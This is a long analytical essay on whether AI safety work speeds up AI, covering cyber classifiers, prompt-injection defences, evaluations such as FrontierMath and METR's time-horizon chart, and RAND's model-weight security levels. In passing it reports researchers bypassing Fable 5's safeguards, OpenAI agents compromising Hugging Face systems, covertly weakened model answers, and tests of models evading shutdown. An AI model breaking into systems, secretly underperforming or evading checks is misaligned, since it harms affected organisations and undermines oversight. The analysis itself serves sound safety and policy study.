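Companies would have released less capable models even without a defence. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, so a better cyber classifier would not have brought its release forward. The deployment effect became important only when models were dangerous enough that companies would not sell them to everyone without a defence.

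Anthropic's cheaper models have since reached a similar level. One of the company's tests measures how many previously published software vulnerabilities a model can rediscover. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent without its safeguards, compared with 78.3 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Without cyber defences, Anthropic would have to consider restricting these cheaper models too.

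### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after launch because the US government doubted the model's safeguards. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

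Anthropic considered this a minor failure. It found that less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said the researchers had reached only routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. We know less about the government's reasoning because, according to the newsletter *Grounded*, the order gave no specific details of the risk.

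Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By September, Anthropic was allowing everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is much the same kind of task.

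The suspension is better evidence that defences affect deployment than the companies' own statements, because an outside authority kept a product off the market when it doubted the defence. We can't credit Fable's return to the new classifier alone, because Anthropic and the government also spent those weeks reviewing the evidence together, and Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to future models. The government also sometimes intervenes before a safeguard has failed. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners.

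### Prompt injection and the sale of agents

Christiano's argument fits defences against prompt injection much better. An attacker who hijacks an agent usually harms the customer using it, so customers have a direct reason to pay for an agent that resists these attacks.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, shows how defences can affect a product's launch. In August 2025, Anthropic offered the agent to only 1,000 subscribers and said it wanted to improve its defences before a wider release. In its tests, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. In November, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time against a newer model on a different test, and opened the agent to all subscribers on its most expensive plan.

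OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, which includes an agent, in October 2025. Two months later it wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A weak defence therefore need not prevent a launch, but it may limit what customers let the agent do.

Even a low success rate can matter if an agent faces many attacks. If each attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attacks will succeed. A customer might accept that risk when the agent is comparing hotel prices, but not when it can transfer money.

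In 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external prompt-injection benchmark, and OpenAI called Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies clearly think customers care about robustness. Neither has said it would have kept its agents off the market without the improvement.

### How much does an earlier release matter?

The 2026 releases show that defences can bring a product to market sooner, but not how much an earlier product speeds up research. So they do not refute Hendrycks's reply to Christiano that the deployment effect is very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

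Christiano's estimates suggest the effect is small. Suppose that selling a model to the public three months earlier raises investment across the field by 2 per cent (an invented figure) for those three months. If progress responds to investment as weakly as Christiano's earlier guesses imply, the extra money brings later progress forward by about half a day. He also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent.

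A company's own researchers can also use a model before the public does. Anthropic's engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for difficult software projects before the models' release. The classifiers on the public version therefore have little effect on how much a model helps its developer build the next one.

Defences inside the company can affect capability research more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August, when it had stricter security and monitoring requirements in place. These controls guard against what the model itself might do, and OpenAI would not continue that run without them. If better controls had been ready in advance, OpenAI might have avoided several weeks of delay.

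Some safeguards slow capability research elsewhere. Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to stop competitors from training models on its answers. At launch, Anthropic made Fable give weaker answers to requests classified as frontier AI development, without telling users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users when the restriction applied, but kept the restriction.

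## Do dangerous-capability evaluations and governance research speed up AI?

People think dangerous-capability evaluation and governance research speed up AI less than most other safety research does, mainly because neither changes a model. Any effect they have on its pace has to come from what other people do with the results.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argues that developers must be able to identify dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or manipulation. To find them, evaluators need hard, realistic, reliably scored tasks and ways to get a model's best performance. Someone trying to build a more capable model needs much the same things.

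### Who paid for FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a developer paying for an outside evaluator's test is FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, created it to test a general capability, not a dangerous one.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch set aside for independent testing. Epoch cannot share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI gave it before announcing its o3 model in December 2024, a month after the benchmark's launch. Many of the mathematicians who contributed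 had not known about the arrangement.

OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the result but said Epoch could not vouch for it without its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it the following April, though both the model and the set of problems had changed.

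Epoch says OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can optimize for a test without training on it, by trying several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best. Private access would have made this easier for OpenAI than for its competitors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the 2026 revision, says that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Only 12 of the benchmark's 338 problems are public.

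### Tests as training material

Developers can now use tests more directly, to train models. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems requires tasks with automatic graders, which evaluators also build. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell these tasks. A laboratory can use the same task to test a model, train it with reinforcement learning, or collect successful attempts for it to imitate. An employee of one supplier estimated that customers wanted tasks for reinforcement learning 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. Another interviewee thought the best makers of training tasks were probably people who create benchmarks that others actually use.

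A test is not much use for this kind of training until models begin to pass it. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the chance that $n$ independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is zero for a model that never succeeds, but about 73 per cent for one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time. A dangerous-capability test therefore becomes useful for training at about the time it starts to give a warning.

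Some evaluators now build tasks for training AI. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate computer work* describes a company founded by former Epoch employees Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Mechanize says that leading laboratories use its tasks to train or measure models. Each task must expose a real weakness in the best current models, and engineers must explain in detail why those models fail.

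The founders' move upset people who thought money meant for AI safety had helped fund their earlier work. Others replied that Epoch was not really a safety organisation and that the founders had long doubted the usual arguments about AI risk. This is one anecdote, and the founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch.

Laboratories can also buy tasks from many other suppliers. Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so 300 ordinary tasks would cost at most $600,000. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. In a market that large, tasks from safety evaluators probably make little difference unless they cover skills that nobody else tests.

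### What evaluators withhold

Evaluators also develop elicitation methods that other people could copy. In her talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who co-founded the evaluation group METR, describes testing whether a model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Her team wrote a small amount of code that turned the language model into an agent that could run programs. If code like this gets more out of a model than existing agent code does, a company could use it in a product.

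The team, then called ARC Evals, was cautious about publishing such details. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts, the agents' design and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Some people in the field worried that this information would help others build better agents.

Evaluators have other reasons for secrecy. Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath private because a score means little if a model has already seen the answers. WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons, was published with sensitive questions removed. Withholding questions for either reason also makes it harder for developers to train on them.

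### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano, whose organisation housed ARC Evals, thought the team should eventually publish much more. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written in 2023 at the team's request, he makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He argues that companies take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and that evidence of dangerous capabilities is a major reason for governments to act. The people pushing AI forward fastest already know roughly what models can do, so published results mostly inform other people.

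As in the argument over RLHF, Christiano expects some of the lost time to come back later, when it is more useful for safety work. Here he gives rough numbers. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would give back half a day, and that a later day is worth about twice as much as a present one. If a fraction $c$ of the lost day comes back, and each later day is worth $v$ present days, the net gain in present days is

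$$cv-1.$$

With $c=0.5$ and $v=2$, the result is zero. Christiano is sympathetic to values of $c$ from 0 to 0.9, which give results ranging from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He advises against speeding up agents on purpose but worries less about doing it by accident.

He also doubted that most innovations in agent design depended on any one group. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found that it could reason step by step in writing, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model.

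In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Habryka agreed that sharing was probably good overall but disputed that progress on agents was good for safety. Christiano expected agents to work through steps people could understand, whereas Habryka expected developers to train agents directly on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to audit. Christiano replied that such training would make only a marginal difference. Habryka was closer to right about training, since reinforcement learning on whole tasks is now central to how laboratories improve their models.

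This weakens part of Christiano's case. He thought progress came mainly from scale and depended little on researchers knowing in detail what models could and couldn't do. Mechanize now sells tasks designed around that kind of knowledge. Developers still learn little from a published score, but a graded task or an analysis of why a model failed is more useful to them than it was in 2023.

Another commenter thought evaluators should first ask what people would have tried anyway. In 2023, someone gave an AI agent the goal of destroying humanity and called it ChaosGPT. If users are going to try something like this soon after a model's release, evaluators can reasonably test it first under controlled conditions. Building a more capable version that nobody else would have built is harder to justify.

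Most people in the field seem to have agreed with Christiano, at least about measurement. In 2023, the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra asked 47 senior people working on existential risk from AI whether she should fund better measurements of what language-model systems could do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits were greater. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. But Cotra had chosen whom to ask, and some critics may have held back because she had influence over funding and the survey was not anonymous. Soares, one of the four with no idea, thought evaluations might well create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when models became dangerous.

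### METR's time-horizon chart

Published scores can also advertise progress. METR's best-known chart compares AI agents with human experts on tasks in programming and AI research. METR records how long each task takes an expert, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes an expert time $t$, the model's estimated chance of success is

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

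where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of success on a task that takes an expert two hours.

*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that AI companies compete for the highest score on METR's chart and that investors study it closely. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, which urges founders to be more ambitious, calls the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". It extends METR's trend and expects agents to reliably do a century of expert work by 2037.

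METR's own account of the chart gives little support to forecasts like this. METR (2026) warns that it is hard to say anything useful about time horizons of months or years. Its test tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require collaboration. Extending the task set in different reasonable ways could also produce quite different trends.

There is good evidence that the chart attracts attention, but only anecdotal evidence that it has raised investment. Companies had other reasons to spend more, including rapidly growing sales. Suppose the chart had raised investment across the field by 1 per cent (an invented figure) for a year. Christiano, writing about RLHF, guessed that 10 per cent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by 3 per cent. If money works the same way, progress would have been 0.3 per cent faster that year, a gain of about one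 day, not counting any later slowdown that would offset it.

Evaluations can also discourage investors. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made software developers 19 per cent slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Sceptics treated the result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. In 2026, METR estimated that the tools made developers about 20 per cent faster.

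Epoch AI intends its data to be useful to investors. *What is Epoch?* says that up-to-date information is crucial for both investment and governance decisions, and that without such work only a few people close to the technology would have it. This is similar to Christiano's argument for informing outsiders, but those outsiders include investors.

### Warnings that attracted founders and money

Technical governance work has fewer ways to speed up AI than advocacy does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that methods for confirming how much computing power a developer used are unlikely to improve any model. Such methods could still affect deployment. For example, a government that could check the location of exported chips might allow sales it would otherwise have blocked.

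Advocates need people's attention, but they can't control what people do once convinced that AI will be powerful. OpenAI's founding is the best-documented example. In 2014, Elon Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that such machines were probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he emailed Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

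The email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is unusually good evidence of why OpenAI was founded because Altman gave this reason before the company existed. But he was also trying to win over Musk, who already feared Google's lead, so he had a motive to emphasise this reason.

Altman later gave similar credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has warned about AI for decades. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. DeepMind's founders had met Peter Thiel, an early investor in the company, through a conference that MIRI helped organise.

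Money from people worried about AI also helped Anthropic grow. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. A year later, the company received about $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also funded AI safety work.

Without warnings about AI's dangers, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have started later, taken a different form or not existed. How much the warnings sped up AI overall is much less clear. Google already owned DeepMind, and neural networks were already valuable to large companies, so many of the same researchers would have done similar work elsewhere. But if OpenAI brought large language models forward by even a few months, the warnings that led to its founding may have sped up AI more than RLHF did.

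### Warnings and state rivalry

The best-documented case of a warning contributing to an arms programme comes from nuclear physics. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant for experiments was only $6,000. The programme expanded much more after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took its findings to Roosevelt.

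The letter led directly to the first committee, but the technical assessment did more to secure funding. A government may likewise pay more attention to an evaluation that demonstrates an AI capability than to a general warning. Fear of a rival can also be exaggerated, as it was with Germany, which never mounted a full-scale effort to build a bomb.

The evidence that safety warnings increased rivalry between countries over AI is anecdotal. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Warnings about AGI may have helped convince the commission's members that the technology was worth racing for, but AI companies' claims may have done so too.

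Policy meetings can also attract investment in AI. The first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, focused on severe risks. At a later summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, France promoted €109 billion of planned AI investment. The investors probably had good commercial reasons to invest even without a summit.

### When tests delay a model

Evaluations and governance can also slow AI down, especially when a developer has committed to act on the results. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to take particular precautions if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, notes that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments.

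OpenAI's own rules led it to slow work on GPT-6 Astra until it had adequate safeguards, but it released the model less than four weeks after the slowdown became public. The delay affected only OpenAI, so competitors could carry on. A delay of a few weeks at a leading laboratory could still outweigh a gain as small as the one in the invented example about METR's chart. Evaluations could therefore slow AI overall, but nobody has measured their net effect.

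An evaluation can also delay a model and then help clear it for release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first large open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks and found it still fell below the company's "High" danger threshold. OpenAI released the model in August and said these results contributed to its decision.

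## Does securing model weights carry a capability externality?

One would expect weight security to have the smallest capability externality of any area in this comparison, because it only stops people from copying or tampering with a model, whereas evaluations show developers where a model is weak. Bucknall and colleagues rated the externality of weight security "minimal", but only for standards that states might share. If protecting weights speeds up AI at all, it does so by making investment safer, meeting conditions that companies have set for their own projects, or opening new markets.

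### What it takes to protect the weights

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts. It focuses on weights because they are the product of everything a developer spends on training. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also ignore the developer's safeguards.

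RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, perhaps by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, access to protected networks or data, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff. A company that defends well against one category is still exposed to the rest. RAND therefore defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop, and each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

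| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, an insider threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
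| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are enormous and text is small. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second. The model could still send its users about 250,000 tokens of text every second, but copying the weights over the same connection would take 23 days. (The limit is invented.)

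Level 4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. This protection is still incomplete. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for some of the protection and that commercial products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

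### How secure are the leading developers?

When RAND published its 2024 report, it said few leading developers had adopted its priority measures, although all were feasible within a year. Progress since then seems modest. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed people placed both companies at level 3 or just below. Reuters could not verify this.

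In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security and says that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully reached level 3. Gupta also notes that Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its defences would not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. Anthropic thought no other leading developer could stop them either. The admission is probably accurate, because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

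Level 3 should be achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to twelve months.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that most major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Weights have also leaked without a break-in, as Meta's did in 2023.

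### Does strict security slow research?

None of the measures in the table shows anyone how to train a better model, and the stricter ones get in researchers' way. RAND says that level 4 requires much bigger sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on outgoing data cheap and very effective, but others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work.

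Thiergart and colleagues describe level 5 in the most detail. The whole research network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, each set of weights would sit in a "weight enclave" in a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives.

This would be a serious obstacle for a company that spreads one training run across several data centres, because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training might become infeasible. One speculative alternative is to carry the updates between sites once a day.

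Interpretability researchers would face the same restrictions whenever they needed the weights. Level 5 might therefore give safety researchers more time before the next generation of models but reduce how much they could do in that time.

All this evidence consists of expert judgment and plans. No company appears to have published a comparison of its research speed before and after it tightened security. Rosen also expects stronger protection to slow model development. Companies have put off measures that RAND thought they could take within a year, which may be because the measures were burdensome or just because the companies had other priorities. At level 3, security probably slows research only slightly, since researchers can do most of their work through restricted software without being able to copy the weights.

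### Does protecting weights encourage investment?

The simplest argument that weight security speeds up AI resembles the argument for patents. Companies will spend more on a training run if they expect to keep the result to themselves. Suppose a developer expects to earn $V$ from a model if nobody steals it, theft has a probability $p$, and a theft would cost the developer a share $s$ of those earnings. The expected earnings are then

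$$V(1-ps).$$

As an invented example, suppose better security cuts the risk of theft from 20 to 5 per cent, and a theft would cost a company a quarter of its earnings. Expected earnings would then rise by about 4 per cent. If companies across the field responded by spending 4 per cent more for a year, later progress would come about four days sooner under Christiano's earlier guesses about investment. The real effect today is probably smaller. Companies have kept increasing their spending despite weak security, so fear of theft can't be holding them back much.

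*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in calling for public money for security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations, so some caution is appropriate. But if theft threatened much of a laboratory's income, the laboratory would have a good commercial reason to pay for the protection itself.

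The argument could become stronger. A state that stole today's models would struggle to win over the developer's customers, so $s$ is fairly low. Thiergart and colleagues expect leading models' value to come increasingly from automating research inside the laboratory. A thief could use a stolen model for that without any customers.

### Security as permission to continue

Securing weights can also advance capabilities more directly, by meeting conditions in companies' own rules. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this approach as conditional: if a model passed a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights. If a security team has those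 safeguards ready, the company can train or release the model sooner.

The team speeds up a model's release only if the company would otherwise have waited for better security. Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that it would have. Its policy that took effect on 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to stop. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. If there is a one-in-four chance (another invented figure) that a company would have waited six months for better security, having that security ready brings the release forward by about six weeks on average.

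OpenAI held back a large training run in August 2026, which is a better example of a condition that actually delayed training. The company was waiting for controls on its own agents, not for protection against thieves. But Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against a rogue model to overlap substantially with defences against foreign states, so better weight security could have shortened the delay.

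Level 5 may eventually play this role on a larger scale. The draft standard is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and the group behind it wants laboratories to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. If a government required level 5 before a laboratory could fully automate its research, engineers who had worked out how to reach that level would allow the automation to happen sooner. Their work would also make it much less likely that a rival could steal the result.

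Security can also open new markets. A defence ministry may refuse to send its secrets to a company's data centre, while the company may refuse to install its best model on the ministry's computers in case someone copies it. Gekker and colleagues propose tamper-resistant hardware modules that hold the weights, which could remove the company's objection. Confidential computing could help with the ministry's objection by hiding a customer's data from whoever runs the machines. But cloud providers and chip makers already sell it for that purpose, so AI safety research would account for only part of any resulting sales.

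### What would a thief gain?

Weight security prevents theft and so keeps capabilities from spreading, which is the reverse of a knowledge spillover. How much this helps depends on how soon rivals would have had an equally good model anyway. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones.

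If rivals match a model $L$ months after its release, and its developer uses it privately for $d$ months before that, a thief who steals it as soon as it is finished gains a head start of at most

$$d+L$$

months. With a four-month lag and three months of private use, that is seven months. The head start could be longer for a model that the developer never releases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one, and quotes Anthropic as saying that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to release. Comparisons of public models therefore understate what a thief might get.

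Stealing a model does not by itself advance the frontier, because the model already exists. The theft could advance it indirectly if the thief used the model to speed up research, or if the victim hurried to restore its lead. The thief would still need many chips, and China is short of them. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive wanted 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000.

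Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. RAND counts distillation among its 38 attacks, and its level 3 measures limit how many answers each account can request. But isolating the weights does not protect answers that a company sells to the public. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese laboratories accused of copying its models. Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its Kimi K3 model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

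Securing weights is less effective at slowing the spread of ordinary skills that a public model shows any customer, because competitors can copy those skills by training on the model's outputs (distillation). Security matters more for abilities the public version refuses to use, such as advanced hacking, and for models that stay inside the company.

Stolen training methods might be worth more to a rival than a stolen model, which soon goes out of date. A later RAND report on protecting these "algorithmic insights" finds them harder to secure than weights because they are spread across an organisation. Keeping them secret would directly slow the spread of knowledge between companies. It would probably also slow the whole field more than securing weights does, since other researchers would have to rediscover each method.

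### AI built for cyberdefence

Weight security and AI for cyberdefence have different capability externalities, though both are sometimes called "AI security". Guards, encryption and access rules protect a model without improving it. A team building an AI system to find and repair software flaws, however, is usually trying to make the system better at understanding code.

That skill also helps attackers, and Hendrycks's list of safety areas included the objection that funders would have to strongly discourage research that improves attack capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software, shows how closely defense and attack are now linked. Anthropic launched it after tests showed that its new model was much better at cyberattacks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

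Even the safeguards on leading models have trouble distinguishing defence from attack. Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Claude's safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

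Cyberdefence also suits the training methods that have recently improved models most. A program can often check whether a model has found a real flaw or repaired one successfully, and developers can use the result as a reward. Training on such tasks should improve a model's programming more generally, much as training it to find errors in proofs can help it write better proofs.

A funder who supports "AI security" could fund work with quite different capability externalities. Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities and research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth. Confidential computing leaves a model's abilities unchanged, but a model that writes more secure code is a better programmer, and developers would want it even if they had no interest in safety.

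## Does commercial demand show which safety work has spillovers?

Companies would pay for some safety work, such as better code security, even if nobody worried about AI risk. This demand can serve as a quick guide to capability externalities. Work that companies would pay for probably improves their products, which is a reason to expect a larger externality. But companies would probably also do this work without help from safety researchers, which is a reason to expect that a safety researcher who does it changes little, either for safety or for the speed of AI development.

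A simple formula puts the two together. Suppose a researcher makes a method available $L$ years before companies would have developed it. In each of those years, the method brings a safety benefit $b$ and does harm $h$ by speeding up AI, measured in the same units. The net benefit is

$$L(b-h).$$

Demand raises $h$, because more developers use a method that sells, and it usually lowers $L$, because more people are looking for such a method. To use invented numbers, a method that no customer wants might have $b=3$, $h=1$ and $L=5$, which gives a net benefit of 10. A method that every company wants might have $b=3$, $h=4$ and $L=0.25$, which gives a net loss of 0.25. The harm from work on the second method is only a fortieth of the benefit from work on the first. If companies had needed five years to find the second method too, the loss would have been 5.

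Commercial demand does not always lead to a faster solution. Companies badly want agents that resist prompt injection, but OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

### Critch's neglect scores

In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas on how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He based several forecasts on commercial incentives. The table shows his scores for five of the areas, where 10 is the most neglected. Out-of-distribution robustness means coping with inputs unlike the training data, and multi-agent reinforcement learning means training several AI agents that interact.

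| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) | Critch's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | Advertisers depend on it |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 5 | 3 | 1 | Companies need it to launch products |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | It provides useful training tasks for AI |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | It could help developers work faster |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | It had grown little in universities |

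Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He also rated how much each area would help prevent extinction-level risks from AI. He gave preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 and interpretability 8, even though he expected companies to take up interpretability too. He thought it could help institutions hold one another to account, and said he might lose enthusiasm if commercial or military aims took over the field.

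He uses both inferences to argue against preference learning. He says that companies will do the work anyway, and that progress on alignment will bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them. But the more likely companies are to do the work, the less any one researcher can speed up the arrival of those systems. His objection is stronger against safety researchers as a group, because companies would have needed longer to replace all of their work.

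Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, also thought that companies had strong incentives to build AI that tries to do what people want. Largely for that reason, he put the risk of an existentially bad failure at only 10 per cent if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. But he disagreed with Critch about priorities. He did not think these incentives made the problem less pressing than governance, and he was much more optimistic than Critch that governance would turn out adequately by default.

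A research area can deserve more people even when companies already do most of the work in it. A 10 per cent existential risk is still enormous, and extra research that cut it by a tenth would remove one percentage point of risk.

### Where companies now publish

The forecasts for preference learning and interpretability look accurate so far. Human feedback and interpretability accounted for 50 of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted. Agent foundations was part of the category "safety by design", which had two papers.

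A later count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers the whole field. It used language models to classify papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 published over the six years, 761 were mainly about interpretability, 398 were about alignment training and 37 were about agent foundations.

The forecast for robustness is harder to check. Silva puts general robustness research in a separate class outside safety, while Delaney and colleagues group it with resistance to deliberate attacks. They also think companies are especially likely to keep robustness work private because publishing it could help attackers.

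Critch may have been right about interpretability for reasons other than commercial demand. Many of the researchers at these conferences work in universities and have no product to sell. Among the companies, Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers and suggest that its values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy estimated that their sample also missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability research from the period.

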